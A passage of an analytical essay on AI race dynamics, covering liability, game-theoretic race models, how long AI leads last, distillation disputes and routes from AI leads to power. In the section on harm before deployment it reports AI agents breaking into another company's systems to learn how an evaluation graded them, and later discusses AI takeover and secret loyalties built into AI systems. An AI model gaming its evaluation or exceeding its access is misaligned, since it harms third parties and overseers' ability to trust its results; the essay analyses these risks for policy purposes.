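Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Social media companies use AI to choose what each person sees, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to do this more. Market forces arguably did not align the companies' revenues with the public interest, and regulators were slow to act. One reason is that a car crash is easy to trace to a car, while researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. In the calculation above, F may be close to zero even when the total harm is large. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

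Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that customers will push companies to make their models safer without any agreement. In September 2026, responding to a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down, he said that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that companies face liability if their systems cause harm, and that trust and alignment would increasingly set models apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait too.

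The delay shows that at least one company thought it could hold back alone, which is hard to reconcile with a desperate race. But it is a single case, and Meta reported it about itself. The argument also overlooks that an agent aligned with its user does what the user wants, which may not be safe for others. In an example that Narayanan and Kapoor use for a different purpose, a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, is satisfied with the result, and sends it to an employee as part of a fraud. Buyers have good reason to reject a product that endangers them, but much less reason to reject one that endangers strangers, such as Elaine Herzberg in the Uber case and the children in front of the school buses in the Waymo case.

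### What liability can reach

Liability law is supposed to protect such people. In most American states, anyone injured by a defective product, including a bystander, can sue its manufacturer, often without having to prove carelessness. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product. But product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage, so it leaves out many of the losses an AI system might cause. Victims must also show that a defect caused the harm, which has been difficult in cases about social media.

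A company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society (0.5% of $1 trillion). But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution is worth only $500 million to its owners, half of what it costs. A company that cares only about profit won't buy it, even if the courts work perfectly. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer demanded the precaution, but an insurer's assets are limited too. Regulators can avoid the problem by requiring the precaution in advance, if they know what to require.

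Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this limit, writing that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents and want to prevent it by decentralising the technology. That policy is reasonable, but liability will not address the most serious accidents while a few very large companies lead the field.

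### Harm before there is a customer

The argument from customers also assumes that the danger comes from products they can refuse to buy. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so customers had no chance to refuse them. Product liability doesn't clearly apply before a product is on the market, so a victim might have to prove that the developer was careless. The break-in also complicates the claim that companies don't attack each other, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company even though OpenAI hadn't ordered them to.

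Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. They responded to the new incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They write that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, as a key way to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's phrase. This keeps their original remedy of making companies responsible, but extends it to work that customers never see.

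Zuckerberg said Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves, and that other companies could do the same. Customers can't check a promise about work inside the laboratories by using the product, so an auditor or a regulator has to check it.

### If adoption outruns the regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor also say their case would be weaker if people adopted AI too quickly for officials to intervene in time, because regulation would be harder. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. Waymo's tenfold growth in two years is at least a partial exception, in the industry they chose as their example. But that growth followed many years of slow development, and officials can still keep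 up with a fleet of 4,000 cars. A recall in June covered nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A company can put a new model online for millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that availability isn't adoption, since people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but it is less reassuring about agents that a developer runs on its own computers, where nobody else has to change their habits first. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Defenders of the first view fear a race towards such a discontinuity.

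## The view that company races are worse

A third position is that companies hold back less than states would in the same race. Its defenders can accept that companies are subject to the law and don't go to war with each other, because their argument is about what a company and a government each have to lose.

### What a company can lose

A company can't lose more than it is worth, whereas a government answers for its whole population. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a steady rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm they consider. When the firms are tied, both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of safety, but race if it is far ahead. Deliberately slower development would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of the harm to society.

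Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to pay. In their model, two states can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure they chose in the light of expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all case a safe loss is worth 0. Loss of control costs both states C. With two equally capable states and a low level of technological uncertainty, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Then

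pausing together is worth 0.5,

racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

If C is below about 1.6, a state does better by racing alone than by pausing along with the other. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, and a state should pause if it is confident enough that the other will. Above about 8.9, a state should pause whatever the other does.

The model covers only states, but it can easily include a company. A catastrophe that wipes out a company leaves its owners with nothing, just as losing the race would, so C is 0 for them. The company would race even against a rival that was certain to pause, because 0.82 × 0.85 is about 0.70, which is more than 0.5. A government facing the same odds would prefer a mutual pause if it put C at 3, because it counts more of the harm.

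This is the best argument for the third position, but it counts only a company's financial losses. A chief executive who expects to die in the catastrophe has more at stake than shares, and might be as cautious as any government. The argument works best for disasters that ruin many other people but leave a company's managers and investors alive.

### No lawful way to stop a rival

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, other powers have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also endanger its maker if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give a few people so much power that American democracy might not survive. States that care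 about survival are therefore in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

A company has fewer of these reasons to hold back. Its competitors won't bomb its data centres, and it has no constitution to protect. It shares the danger of losing control of AI, but it may consider only the harm to itself.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals could secretly disrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks or strike its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 30% chance of losing everything to sabotage would cut the expected payoff from arming alone from 4 to 2.8. Mutual restraint pays 3, so the game would become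 a stag hunt.

Companies have no lawful equivalent that works as quickly, so the law that keeps their competition peaceful also protects the most reckless company from the others.

How much this matters depends on whether the threat between states is credible, because a threat that governments don't believe won't deter them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

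### More competitors and less patience

Models of the international race usually have two players. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay from a student-style policy contest, puts the number of frontier laboratories in the United States and China at about two dozen. In the earlier hunting party of five, each of the others had to be about 90% likely to stay, and with 24 companies that rises to about 98%. This overstates the problem, because most of the two dozen are too far behind the leaders to spoil cooperation. But new companies can enter, and a promise among today's leaders doesn't bind them.

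Investors may also want results before safety work has had time to benefit the company. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), companies racing for market dominance may neglect safety spending even when it serves their long-term interests, especially startups under pressure to raise revenue quickly. The paper predicts that competition will encourage safety against many ordinary accidents, but warns that companies may neglect catastrophic risks. As evidence, it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

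In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each has room to spend on safety as well as speed. Once there are so many companies that they race at an expected loss, extra resources make AGI less safe.

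### Three companies and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race of this kind numerically. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. They use a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever they choose.

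Danger comes from using a capable system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. Going slowly adds months of exposure, but the companies know more about safety when they reach the most dangerous stage.

A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its basic business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the prize, to 55% if it finishes a year before two rivals that are tied with each other.

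Suppose that one more month of delay by all three companies would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 6%, say from 25% to 26.5%. If they decided together, they would compare that gain with the cost of waiting a month for their money, which Gan sets at 0.25%, and would gladly wait. A company deciding alone sees a different bargain. Its own delay raises everyone's chance by only 2%, because it causes only a third of the danger. It pays the same 0.25% for waiting and loses another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It therefore refuses, and would agree only if the joint benefit of a month's delay were at least

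3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

That is 33 times the 0.25% that would be enough for the companies if they decided together. Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint value.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
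| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to a pause in capability research. The companies still finish because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. If they also had to spend 25% of that computing power on safety, the risk would fall further, to 4.1%. With this requirement but no common rule, the risk would still be 53.6%, partly because the companies would respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

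The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. With no reward for speed, the risk would be 12%. If speed still helped to win the prize but each company counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%. It reaches 75% only when speed helps to win the prize and each company counts just a third of the danger, because the company then gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

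This also explains why companies race harder when there are more of them. With each added company, every company causes a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. With two companies, a company will wait a month only if the delay brings a benefit of at least 5.0%; with four, the benefit must be at least 10.6%. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, each may spend less on research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in all the cases calculated, from one company to five.

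### One company slows down, or all of them publish

If one of the three companies alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop that is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals would barely respond to a company that slowed down only slightly, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

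Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single company can achieve. In their model, a credible promise to go slowly and spend more on safety can lead competitors to slow down too, and may leave all of them better off. Gan also finds that a good example can spread, but shows that most of the danger can remain even then. A company in Gan's race would also have a reason to break its promise, since speeding up again would improve its odds of winning the prize. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls, to have little effect on speed.

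Complete openness works much better in the model. If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance that frontier, exposing the company itself to the danger sooner, along with everyone else. Companies would reduce their research to the level under the common rule without anyone having to impose that rule.

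Openness in practice differs from openness in the model. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and it can withhold some research altogether. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Telling auditors how much a company spends on safety would not have the same effect, since it wouldn't make any capability findings public.

### How far the inputs decide the result

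None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that result. Because the model assumes that companies race this hard, it can't be used as evidence that they do. If they do, it can show how much slower they would go under other arrangements.

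The fit fails under some reasonable assumptions. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes all three companies settle on 50%. With a nine-month period, a company whose rivals spend half their computing power on research would do better to slow almost to a stop or to race at the maximum. The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the shared danger are enough to push companies past 50% without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, below this limit. But those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.

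Racing also adds less risk when the starting risk is lower. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule helps only because safety knowledge grows over time. Without that growth, going slowly would simply prolong the exposure to risk, and the companies would not choose it, nor would the rule require it.

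Finally, the rule maximises value for the companies and leaves out losses to everyone else. A government that counted those losses might want an even slower pace, which supports the argument about what each side stands to lose. But the race doesn't depend on the players being companies. If two states raced under the same assumptions, except that the prize was everything worth having, each would wait a month only for a joint benefit of 8.0%. That is close to the 8.25% for three companies because the larger prize makes up for the smaller number of players.

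### The case that state races are worse

States can also harm each other in ways that companies can't. Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of sabotage as a cause of war, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a source of stability. Both could be right, since the threat may deter most bids for dominance but lead to war over the one it fails to deter. According to Katzke and Futerman, a government might judge, perhaps wrongly, that it could keep a limited strike on a rival's data centres or chip factories from growing into a nuclear exchange.

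Rendall and colleagues add several ways such a judgement could go wrong. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides may go into a conflict expecting to win. One side's networks may be compromised without its knowledge. A race would also encourage governments to automate military decisions, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already lead to war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and China doesn't yet appear determined to race towards it. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an adversary's belief that American AI could dominate other countries would be enough to provoke an attack, even if the belief were false.

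Governments may not be as careful with their populations as the third position assumes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor, while a real government has to win the next election and may put short-term gains first. The official actions they cite as signs of growing concern, such as the Bletchley Park summit, date from 2023 and 2024. Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating their investment even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off between speed and safety for countries as for companies, particularly when countries think others aren't taking comparable precautions. Even a government that considered the risk to all its citizens would leave out most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

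Secrecy is also easier for states. Katzke and Futerman expect a national project to proceed quickly and in secret, without public input. Companies keep secrets too, but they eventually have to show customers a product, and a court can order them to hand over documents.

States also have no court or regulator that could impose a common rule on them, so two governments would have to monitor each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long they could do this if both paused frontier development. Their computing power would continue to grow, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it could catch up. In the paper's example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it resumes after two years. The other side then has less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes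 more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the start. These inputs are illustrative, like those for the three companies. Still, under one proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause for five years, about three times as long as the agreement lasts in the example.

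## How long a lead in AI lasts

The race models described so far assume that the winner benefits from being first. How much it benefits depends largely on how long it stays ahead and what it can earn in that time. Business researchers have debated the benefits of being first since long before AI companies existed.

### Pioneers and followers

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research and listed three main ways a pioneer can benefit. It can gain a technological lead, through experience or by winning a patent race. It can take scarce assets before anyone else does. It can also keep customers because switching to a later product would take time or money. But followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until uncertainty about the technology and its market has cleared, enter when a new technology replaces the old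 one, or exploit an established company's slowness to change.

Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, found the evidence still unsettled. They cited a history of 36 product categories in which 47% of the first companies to sell a product later failed, and the median pioneer led its market for only five years. Earlier studies had missed many of these failures. According to UCLA Anderson Review, their samples of pioneers included many companies that had entered after the real pioneer collapsed. Whether a company counts as a pioneer also depends on how the product is defined. Xerox was a follower in copying machines but a pioneer in plain-paper copiers.

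Lieberman and Montgomery described an analysis of 90 statistical tests for first-mover advantage. Four choices of method, including measuring success by market share and ignoring differences in companies' abilities, made a test more likely to find that pioneers did better. The chance of that finding was 99% for a test with all four and 8% for a test with none. Positive findings in other industries are therefore not enough reason to assume that AI has a large first-mover advantage.

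### How often first place changes hands

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, the first of 17 models to lead between February 2024 and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. GPT-4 may have been an outlier. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also presents the figures as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller improvements.

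Epoch's count makes leads look less secure than they are, because Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the scores behind Epoch's count, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, but the two models were practically level, since the range of uncertainty around each score is more than ten points wide.

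Companies also lead for longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company's own o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days in a row. Fable 5's brief lead was Anthropic's first since 2024. Countries lead for even longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

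### How soon others catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, it calculated how long ago the best closed model had been no better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch treated two models as equal unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

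Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months for the period up to October 2025, so open models don't seem to be closing the gap. The real gap may be larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

A model four months behind may be good enough for many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the recent open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They thought this was new, because DeepSeek's R1, the most famous earlier open model, had done almost no economically valuable work.

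The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 29 cents in four months and 2.5 cents in a year. The rate varied from 9 to 900 times a year across tests and levels of performance, and the fastest falls were recent and may not continue. Other estimates are lower. One cited in *The Price of Progress* is 24.5 times a year for a set of mathematics problems and 3.2 times for a harder set.

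A company that stopped improving its model would soon face much cheaper competition. Epoch AI reached this conclusion by comparing frontier models with the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card, which trail the frontier by a year or less. It expects developers to have trouble keeping a market advantage unless they keep building better models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

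However, the newest abilities can remain expensive even when older ones become cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. A company that is behind may therefore match last year's leader on a small budget but be unable to afford to compete with this year's.

### Learning from a rival's answers

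One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability at lower cost.

1. The developer of the weaker model collects a large number of tasks of the kind it wants its model to do better.
2. It gives them to the stronger model and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It throws out the poor answers.
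4. It trains its own model to produce answers like the ones that remain.

The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts at tasks, and training then reinforces the attempts that score well. Either way, the follower avoids much of the research that went into making the stronger model answer well. It still has to pay for the stronger model's output and for its own training, and its gains are limited by what that output can convey.

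Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. Most leading American developers forbid this in their terms of service, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

### DeepSeek and the accusations of 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem before answering. It came close to the best American models and required less computing power, which shook stock markets and cast doubt on the belief that only companies with enormous resources could compete. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its own reasoning model, only four months earlier. R1 didn't fully match o1-preview on the WeirdML benchmark, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*,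 but open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 there.

OpenAI soon said that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood went further and said that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He pointed to DeepSeek's own paper, which describes using external data to improve the model. But that doesn't prove there was an attack, because a developer can train a model on outside data without setting out to copy a particular rival.

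In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid their origin. According to passages published by The News, OpenAI also said that those employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

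| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Abilities sought | Anthropic's stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies that avoid censored topics | Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
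| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public plans |

None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

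By then the American government had taken up the complaint. On 8 September several agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, says the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese developers. The accusation of double standards has some support outside China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

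Anthropic has fairly specific evidence that Chinese developers used Claude in this way, but it comes from the company's own records, and outsiders can't easily check it. There is much weaker evidence that this use explains the developers' progress. Anthropic says that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three developers, accounts for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the government's advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

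If the accusations are accurate, followers can free-ride quickly. Anthropic says that during its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The accusations also suggest that benchmarks can understate a follower's lag. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios warned in a White House memo that distilled products may only appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. A follower that is four months behind on the tests could therefore be further behind in practice.

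### What a leader can keep

A developer usually has to sell access to its model to make money from it, and trailing competitors can use that access to learn from the model. The developer can protect its lead by withholding the model, but it then loses sales. Epoch AI says leading closed developers sometimes do this for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind that had no score on the index.

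A company can use a model internally before releasing it. If it does so for three months, and others need four months after release to catch up, its lead is seven months, but public data on released models would show only the last four. A rival that doesn't know how strong the unreleased model is may also assume the worst.

Scarce computing power may also protect a leader. A follower with an equally good model can't take many customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Even the leaders run short of computing power. Anthropic announced higher usage limits together with a deal for computing power from SpaceX, which suggests that capacity had been holding it back. Falling prices weaken this advantage to the extent that they mean the same chips can serve more people.

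The evidence on customers is harder to interpret. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues, although it had trailed other companies on Epoch's index for most of the previous two years. Evidently a company can grow very quickly without the top score. Anthropic's customers may be slow to switch, or the index may give too little weight to the coding work that many of them pay for. The company has also been adding features that could make switching harder, such as integrations with Microsoft's office software. But revenue that grew this quickly must have come largely from new business, so it is weak evidence about whether customers would stay if a cheaper model did the same work.

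Followers in AI have strong advantages, especially free-riding, while leaders have at least one plausible advantage in the control of scarce chips. The case that customer lock-in also helps leaders remains weak.

### Whether short leads calm the race

Short leads may mean that racing isn't worth much. If a rival will match any new model within months, a company has little reason to take a serious risk to release it first. Gan's model supports this inference, since the companies in it race far less when speed has no effect on who wins the prize, or when immediate publication stops any of them from getting ahead. Askell and colleagues similarly list a low advantage from defecting among the conditions that favour cooperation.

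One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that short leads keep rivals close together and so make every week matter. The model by Armstrong and colleagues fits this view. At full enmity, a leader whose lead is a quarter as large can take only a quarter of the safety precautions. In that model, the prize is the same size however narrow the lead. The result is more mixed in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that are exactly level will still both pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of safety.

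The two inferences concern different decisions. Suppose leading is worth an extra $100 million a week to a company, and its lead will end the day a rival releases a better model. The company could release its own model two weeks earlier by skipping some tests.

| | Lead of 50 weeks | Lead of 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole lead | $5 billion | $700 million |
| Gain from releasing two weeks earlier | $200 million | $200 million |
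| Gain as a share of the whole lead | 4% | 29% |

The shorter lead is worth much less, but the reward for hurrying is the same. Suppose also that an accident would cost the company $40 billion. Accepting a 5% chance of an accident, at an expected cost of $2 billion, might win the company a lead it would otherwise have missed. That risk is worth taking for a 50-week lead but not for a seven-week one. Skipping two weeks of tests might add only a 0.25% chance of an accident, at an expected cost of $100 million. That is worthwhile in both cases, and companies in an industry with seven-week leads face the temptation about seven times a year instead of once.

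Short leads should therefore discourage companies from risking everything on one release, but they do much less to stop a series of small cuts in safety. That pattern resembles the race to the bottom more than a race for a single prize. It also fits Epoch's observation that companies have to keep improving their models.

All of this assumes the next lead will be worth about as much per week as the last. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, the race has a finish line, and even a narrow lead can decide who gets the prize. A company might reasonably think a seven-week lead is worth little today and still fear being seven weeks behind when AI can do most AI research by itself.

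## Whether the prize is profit or power

Races between companies seem milder than races between states partly because nobody conquers the losers. That reason fails if the winner could control events and not just a market. A losing company might then have no independence and no court able to help it, so survival would be at stake for companies too.

### From research to power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought a single project was more likely to gain one if AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a competitor a few months behind would have no time to catch up. Four things have to happen for a company to gain such an advantage.

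1. AI speeds up AI research. For this, AI has to take over the work that actually limits progress. Writing code faster helps little if the researchers are waiting for something else.
2. A small lead grows. Each advance has to speed up research by more than the next advance has become harder to find, and rivals must be unable to copy the results.
3. The lead becomes military, economic or political power. The company needs something that others can't quickly counter, such as new weapons, a huge share of the world's production, or influence over officials.
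4. Law no longer binds the company. It has to be able to ignore or capture the government, including the police and soldiers who would enforce a court order.

Someone who gives each step an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, should put the whole sequence at about 6%.

### How much AI has sped up research

The best evidence on the first step is an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling of the speed of its research.

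These findings are compatible. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26% of the company's research time and now takes none. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research is only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to eliminate half of the original time to double the speed, and 90% to make research ten times as fast. This calculation is rough because Claude may also help with the work that people lead, and a share of the work isn't necessarily the same share of the time. But it means a modest speed-up today is weak evidence that the speed-up will stay modest.

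Computing power may be a tighter limit than staff. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. If experiments still matter even half that much, a company with a million AI researchers would have most of them waiting for the same chips. Better ideas might reduce the number of experiments a company needs, but nobody knows by how much.

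Whether research then accelerates depends on how fast discoveries get harder. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If it needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and progress slows.

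In the accelerating case, a small lead becomes more valuable even if it stays the same length. A rival four months behind on the same path is less than one doubling behind when the leader completes its first doubling, but more than two behind when the leader completes its eighth. At that point, the leader's AI is over four times as capable as the rival's. A rival that can copy the leader's advances may still close the gap, as rivals have often done in recent years, unless the leader keeps its best model to itself.

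Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects the acceleration soon. In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help. Anthropic's index is consistent with that forecast, but it measures supervised work, and the last part of the job to automate may be the hardest.

### What a company could do with a lead

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running. Any of these people can refuse, which helps protect against coups. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection.

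The paper describes three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions then use. Or a few people could have sole access to the strongest AI abilities in areas such as weapons development, hacking and strategy. A secret loyalty is probably the most worrying of these in a company, because the company would not need its own army if it could lawfully sell its product to people who have one.

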